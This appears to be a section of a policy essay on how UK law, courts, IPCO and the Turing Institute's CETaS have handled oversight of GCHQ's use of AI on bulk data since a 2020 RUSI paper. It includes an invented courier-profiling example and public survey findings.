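When the paper came out, the EU's Court of Justice was considering whether EU law governed the British agencies' bulk communications data. In October 2020, in a case brought by Privacy International, the court ruled that EU law applied when a state made phone and internet companies hand over such data, and that it prohibited indiscriminate handovers. The ruling answered a question about collection that Babuta and colleagues had left open, but it did not cover how the data was later analysed.

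A ruling on French surveillance law the same day, *La Quadrature du Net*, was more relevant to the main gap the paper identified. The court treated automated analysis of everyone's communications data as a serious interference in itself, separate from any later collection of data about the people it flagged. It allowed such analysis only when there was a serious threat to national security, and required a person to re-examine each positive result. Britain's post-Brexit transition ended less than three months later, which greatly reduced the practical effect of both rulings there.

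The Strasbourg court's rulings still bind the UK. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, ruled in *Big Brother Watch v UK* that bulk interception can be lawful if there are safeguards at every stage. It found that Britain's earlier system, which the 2016 Act had replaced, violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved the warrants, a fault that the double lock has since addressed.

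The Grand Chamber also partly answered whether processing by machine intrudes on privacy. It held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of bulk interception, but that the interference increases as the process gets closer to examining a particular person's data. This supported Liberty's view that the early stages interfere with privacy, as well as the government's view that they usually do so less than later ones. AI complicates this sequence because a model can profile everyone in a dataset before an analyst opens any records.

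Duroy and Scheinin (2026) argue in *National Security as Exception* that the court conceded far too much. They say it largely stopped asking whether mass surveillance is proportionate and instead checks whether the right procedures exist. If so, the judgment gives little help with the second and third questions of the *Bank Mellat* test, whether a method works and whether a less intrusive one would be enough. They also cite SURVEILLE, a research project that in 2015 rated mass surveillance as moderately useful at best and extremely intrusive. Anderson's 2016 review of the bulk powers found them much more valuable. Duroy and Scheinin add that the Luxembourg court has recently moved closer to Strasbourg by accepting, on national security grounds, some practices it once ruled out.

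### The 2024 Act and IPCO's position on AI

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 changed the rules on bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information about individuals. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) had examined a government proposal for a "light touch" regime for some of these datasets. The new Part 7A applies to datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge can approve a category of such datasets in advance, and an agency can then add datasets that fit the category without returning to the judge each time.

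Part 7A bears on the gap between collection and analysis. The government's draft code of practice suggested that an agency deciding how private a dataset was could consider what it would do with the data, such as building and testing machine learning models. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but warned that it could count against the agency, because people might have a greater expectation of privacy if their data were used to train models for certain purposes. The Technology Advisory Panel had made a similar argument in 2018, but IPCO's warning concerns a decision that a judge must approve.

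Part 7B covers datasets that an agency examines while another organisation holds them. It closes a small part of the gap by applying the double lock to access, even though the agency collects nothing. It also creates a new difficulty for oversight. IPCO noted that auditing what an agency has looked at may be technically impossible, or unwise because it would create a record of who is under investigation. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticised the draft codes more generally for leaving the regime ambiguous and open to arbitrary use.

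Without a new law, IPCO's inspectors have meanwhile begun to ask about AI that analyses data obtained under the Act, and AI that helps prepare warrant applications or decide what to delete. IPCO (2025) said it mainly wanted to understand how AI might increase the number of people the authorities can investigate, and how it might change the intrusion on them and on others. These inspections address the paper's central gap, but they take place after AI has been used rather than requiring approval beforehand.

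IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel has also produced a practical checklist, the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), although it is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test. It builds on a framework from CETaS and has questions for each stage of a model's life. Several match concerns from 2020. One question is whether a model's results feed into another model without human intervention, which could let cumulative intrusion develop unnoticed. Another is whether people can realistically inspect the number of results produced.

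IPCO received £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, and warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections. The panel has joined inspections at all three agencies, bringing the kind of expertise Babuta and colleagues wanted. But it has only six members, and Computer Weekly has questioned whether that is enough to oversee the intelligence community.

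### Whether Parliament should go further

The case against a new law is that the current one doesn't depend on any particular technology. Its tests of necessity and proportionality apply whether an agency uses a neural network or a card index, and detailed rules about AI would soon be out of date. Babuta and colleagues also quote the legal scholars Julia Black and Andrew Murray, who argue that existing regulators should develop rules for AI in their own fields. IPCO's recent work shows that regulators can do this without new legislation.

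Campaigners reply that guidance is too weak for agencies that work in secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, argues that British agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences". The group relied partly on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its account of what the agencies do is tentative, but its legal argument depends less on inside information. Privacy International's accompanying report points out that the agencies can claim exemptions from parts of data protection, human rights and equality law, and calls for bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

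Others want reform for different reasons. IPCO has called for a broader, clearer code to replace a "complex patchwork of legislation", though it wasn't referring specifically to AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the law on AI across the economy as "patchy and confused" and urged the government to act immediately.

Parliament could close the central gap with a narrow change, without a separate law on AI, by requiring an agency to reassess proportionality and notify IPCO before it applies a substantially new kind of analysis to data it already holds. "Substantially new" would be hard to define without requiring a fresh assessment for every software update. The panel's checklist offers a starting point because it already separates a new capability or a step change in scale from a minor improvement. In the invented example,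 GCHQ would have to justify profiling two million people before it did so, rather than when an analyst opened the first of the 600 files.

The government has not committed to anything so specific. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended the existing powers in November 2026 and said the legal framework would need continued review as AI changes.

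## What GCHQ and CETaS did next, 2021–2026

In February 2021, ten months after the RUSI paper came out, GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, explaining how it meant to use AI. GCHQ described the RUSI study as a "major independent review" and said it takes the findings into account in how it designs and uses AI.

GCHQ's position matches RUSI's most clearly on judgements about people. GCHQ named RUSI among the research partners that favoured augmented intelligence, and expected to leave the decision to an analyst whenever software made predictions about individuals. It also said that users without technical skills must be able to interpret a system's margins of error, which Babuta and colleagues had asked for. GCHQ officials had already argued for augmenting human judgement in 2019, so the RUSI paper probably confirmed this policy more than it changed it. GCHQ also left itself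 room to change the policy, writing that AI was "not yet" sophisticated enough to make such decisions independently.

GCHQ's most useful commitment was to assess necessity and proportionality twice, first when it uses operational data to train or test software and again when it applies the software to operational data. In the invented example of two million people's call records, GCHQ would have to justify using past couriers' records to build the model, then separately justify running it on everyone in the dataset. IPCO can audit both assessments. The commitment covers much of the gap Babuta and colleagues had found between collecting data and analysing it, but it is only GCHQ's own policy, which GCHQ can change without asking Parliament. GCHQ also mentioned cumulative intrusion as a concern but didn't promise to monitor it.

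GCHQ made an exception for cyber defence, where some systems have to block an attack almost instantly. It pointed out that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for someone to approve its decision. That is sensible for blocking a suspicious file, since a mistake usually does little harm and staff can reverse it. It's less clear what should happen when network defence involves a judgement about a person, for example if software locked out an employee because their typing looked unusual.

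Much of the rest was still a plan in 2021. GCHQ was developing a code of practice for its software developers, training for all staff, and a way to refer novel or difficult uses of AI for further review. It described the code as an internal policy, so it published the principles but not the detailed standards.

### The objection from human rights law

The website about:intel, where GCHQ officials had made their case for AI in 2019, soon published a critical response. The critics welcomed GCHQ's openness but objected that the agency had chosen a vague ethical approach over one based on human rights law. GCHQ had written that fairness was something people recognise but "would find difficult to perfectly define". Human rights law offers a more concrete procedure, which is to identify the rights a tool affects and then decide whether the interference with each is lawful. It also gives people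 a way to seek a remedy. The critics also worried that GCHQ concentrated on privacy and treated discrimination mainly as a matter of ethics.

They also objected to GCHQ's definition of necessity. GCHQ told analysts that an activity must serve a valid intelligence requirement and that there must be no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. But the legal test is whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society", and a tool might fail that test even if it were the only way to get the information.

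GCHQ's paper contains a partial answer, because analysts must also weigh the intrusion against the value of the information, which could rule out a tool that passed the first test. That balance would not obviously include wider effects, such as people avoiding a mosque because they fear a model will record that they worship there. The objection about fairness is stronger, because GCHQ promised to minimise bias and check for discriminatory results but gave its analysts no fairness test comparable to its two privacy tests.

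The critics admitted that their approach was difficult in practice, because courts develop human rights law mostly by ruling on things that have already happened, while an agency has to decide beforehand. Two of the RUSI authors took up this problem at a new research centre.

### From RUSI to the Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, launched CETaS in June 2022. Babuta, who had left RUSI for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that had been a partner in RUSI's project for GCHQ, became director of CETaS. Janjeva joined as a research associate. Oswald kept a post at Northumbria University, became a senior research associate at the Turing Institute and sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

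Paul Killworth explained at RUSI in 2019 why GCHQ needed new techniques. By 2022 he was the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security. In techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), he called CETaS "an innovative approach".

The RUSI project and CETaS shared people, and CETaS's later work cites the 2020 paper and revisits its questions, but this does not show that the paper led to the centre's founding. GCHQ had supported the creation of the Turing Institute in 2015 and was already one of its strategic partners. CETaS also had a much wider remit than the RUSI study, and published an analysis of disinformation in Russia's war in Ukraine to mark its launch.

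### Six factors for judging intrusion

In May 2023, CETaS published its most direct sequel to the RUSI paper, *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023). The paper lists questions for officials who want to use automated analytics on data they already hold. The researchers reviewed the law and consulted 14 people from government agencies, law enforcement and legal practice. They also asked participants to judge whether the intrusion in three fictional scenarios was necessary and proportionate. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, also chairs IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel.

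The questions fall under six factors. The table applies some of them to the invented case, in which GCHQ wants to profile two million people and flag 600 who resemble past terrorist couriers.

| Factor | Some of the questions | The courier model |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Is there enough training data? Could the agency analyse less? | A dozen past couriers is very little to learn from. GCHQ could start with people who have been in contact with a suspect. |
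| Results | Is this a step change in scale? Could errors lead to harm? | Analysts once looked up about 400 numbers. The model would profile two million people, and an error could put an innocent person under surveillance. |
| Human inspection | When does a person first check the output, and is the workload feasible? | Only after the model has profiled everyone. At two hours a file, checking 600 people would take 1,200 hours. |
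| Tool design | Is this a new capability or an existing process made automatic? | It is new, since analysts could not have profiled two million people by hand. |
| Data management | Who has access, and when will the agency delete the data? | GCHQ must decide what happens to the profiles of the people it did not flag, as well as to the original records. |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and serious is the threat? | An attack expected next week could justify more errors than a search lasting a year. |

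These questions are more practical than the four in the *Bank Mellat* test. An official who answers them should know whether a smaller dataset would do and how many people would have to check the results, which makes it easier to say whether a less intrusive method exists. They don't produce a verdict, so two officials could give the same answers and still disagree about whether to run the courier model. Janjeva and colleagues did not intend the questions to settle the matter. Several of their interviewees distrusted numerical scores, and one concern was that a mathematical approach would give "false confidence".

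One question under "results" is how intrusion grows as a system affects more people, which is particularly hard to answer here. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered this when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Bridges won on other grounds, but the court found the effect on his privacy negligible and said that such an effect "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". GCHQ might argue from this that two million negligible intrusions are still negligible.

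The comparison is loose, though. The police system automatically deleted the faces it could not match, while the courier model would work out where each person lives and worships, which is not negligible even for one person. Janjeva and colleagues also contrast the ruling with the Investigatory Powers Act, which gives bulk personal datasets special treatment because most people in them are of no intelligence interest.

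The researchers also offer a reading of the Act that could close much of the gap without new legislation. When an agency selects material from bulk interception for examination, the selection must be necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". They take this to require a fresh assessment each time, whether a person or a program does the examining. This is only their interpretation, and an agency could reply that a model profiling a whole dataset has not yet selected anything.

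They acknowledge the study's limits. The sample was small, and people without practical experience of such decisions were a minority, so the findings may not apply widely. The interviewees rarely or never mentioned how intrusion scales or how much data a system uses, and both matter greatly in the courier case. The list of questions is not exhaustive, and it covers privacy but not other rights, which was also a complaint about GCHQ's paper.

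The 2023 report repeats the RUSI paper's call for "processes" to monitor the risk of cumulative intrusion and adds a concrete first step. An organisation could count its automated systems each year, measure how fast its data processing is growing and map which systems feed into others.

### Evidence that anyone uses the framework

Janjeva and colleagues recommended that every organisation with powers under the Act adopt the framework. In a newspaper article, Calder expressed hope that it could become part of existing authorisation and compliance processes.

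The best public evidence of uptake is the checklist that IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel published in April 2025. According to IPCO (2025), the panel developed it with experts from CETaS. The panel added useful questions to the CETaS framework, including why the past should be a good predictor of future behaviour.

Calder co-wrote the framework and chairs the panel, so the checklist doesn't show that an unconnected body examined CETaS's work and chose to adopt it. The panel's advice cannot bind the judges who approve warrants. There is no public confirmation that GCHQ, MI5 or MI6 uses either document. They may well do so in secret, since IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page says much of the panel's own advice is too sensitive to publish. IPCO could make this clearer by reporting how many proposed uses of AI the agencies changed or dropped after an assessment using either document.

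### How analysts and ministers handle uncertain results

Babuta and colleagues had worried in 2020 that analysts would defer to software. In December 2022 Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Babuta published a CETaS study of how analysts work with machine learning. Janjeva and colleagues quote its finding that analysts generally considered missing a real threat the most serious kind of error. Analysts were also likely to tolerate more false alarms when they were short of time or the stakes were high.

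This complicates the case for augmented intelligence. Having an analyst make the final decision protects people from being judged by software alone, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how many innocent people have their records opened. An analyst afraid of missing one courier might ask for the 6,000 closest matches instead of 600. That would intrude on more people and take time away from the most likely suspects.

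CETaS then studied how to communicate AI-assisted intelligence to senior decision-makers in government, as described in *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI* (Tsolova, 2024). GCHQ commissioned the study jointly with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces intelligence assessments for ministers and senior officials. The researchers spent seven months consulting people in the agencies, assessment bodies and other departments.

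Ministers find a margin of error harder to understand than analysts do, because ministers never see the software. A minister who reads in an assessment that a model matched a recorded voice to a particular general with 80% confidence needs to know whether the model was right in about 80% of similar tests, or whether the figure is only a score it attaches to its output.

### What the public thinks about machine intrusion

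Janjeva and colleagues had suggested regular surveys of how intrusive people find automated analysis. In April 2025 CETaS published the results of a survey and a citizens' panel. According to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), the polling company interviewed 3,035 UK adults online in October and November 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. It also surveyed a separate booster sample of 519 people aged 18–24. Computer Weekly reported that the citizens' panel had 33 members.

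Support depended heavily on the purpose. Tech Monitor reported that 79% supported the agencies collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, and 75% supported it to detect foreign spies. Only 52% approved of using the data to inform long-term strategy and policy, and 28% approved of sharing it with commercial organisations. Twenty-eight per cent opposed using personal data to train automated tools that predict behaviour, a use closer to the courier case. Young adults and vulnerable people were less supportive overall.

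Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) found in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* that the public did not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than processing by a person. This is the most important result for the machine intrusion dispute. People also cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy intrusion.

Some officials had assumed otherwise. In 2022 a government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues it mattered that the first stages of machine selection happened without "being apparent to human consciousness". Most of the public evidently doesn't find that reassuring by itself. An agency that wants public support for automation would probably do better to publish evidence that its tools are accurate and treat people fairly.

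The survey can't settle whether machine processing is less intrusive. Courts can disagree with most people about whether an interference with privacy exists or is acceptable. Public opinion could have some influence on the newer rules for datasets in which people have little reasonable expectation of privacy, but a judge still has to decide what is reasonable. The 79% support for investigating terrorism also doesn't show how many people would accept a model that profiled them along with two million others.

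Many people were also judging agencies they knew little about. Computer Weekly reported that 61% said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7% said they understood it a lot. Tech Monitor reported that only 15% were fully aware that the agencies could gather information about UK residents without the residents' knowledge.

Powell and colleagues concluded that teaching people about the oversight system would probably increase trust significantly. This has some support, since participants who had assumed there was little oversight were reassured when they learned about the procedures. But people also became more concerned when they learned what the agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data. A public campaign that explained only the safeguards might therefore raise trust without making people much better informed.

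### CETaS in 2026

Under pressure from ministers, the Turing Institute turned towards defence and security in 2025, and the change was turbulent. By late 2026 it looked steadier. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory. Stan's *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026) reported that the institute's head, George Williamson, was arguing that Britain needed its own AI so that it did not depend on foreign systems that someone could cut off.

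CETaS remained active throughout this period. Janjeva was still writing for it in January 2026, when it published *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026), which identified technology trends for the year. In April the centre published a study of future AI breakthroughs. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) summarised the study as a warning against relying on ever larger models. CETaS was recruiting again that summer.

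CETaS's stated mission has changed slightly. In 2023 it was to "inform UK security policy" through research. In the 2026 job advertisement, the Alan Turing Institute said the mission was to "strengthen UK security", and the first task it listed for the centre was advising the national security community on the effective and responsible use of AI. The successful candidate would need security clearance, which should help CETaS study work that outsiders can't see. But some of the most detailed public research on how the agencies should use AI comes from a centre that exists partly to help them use it.
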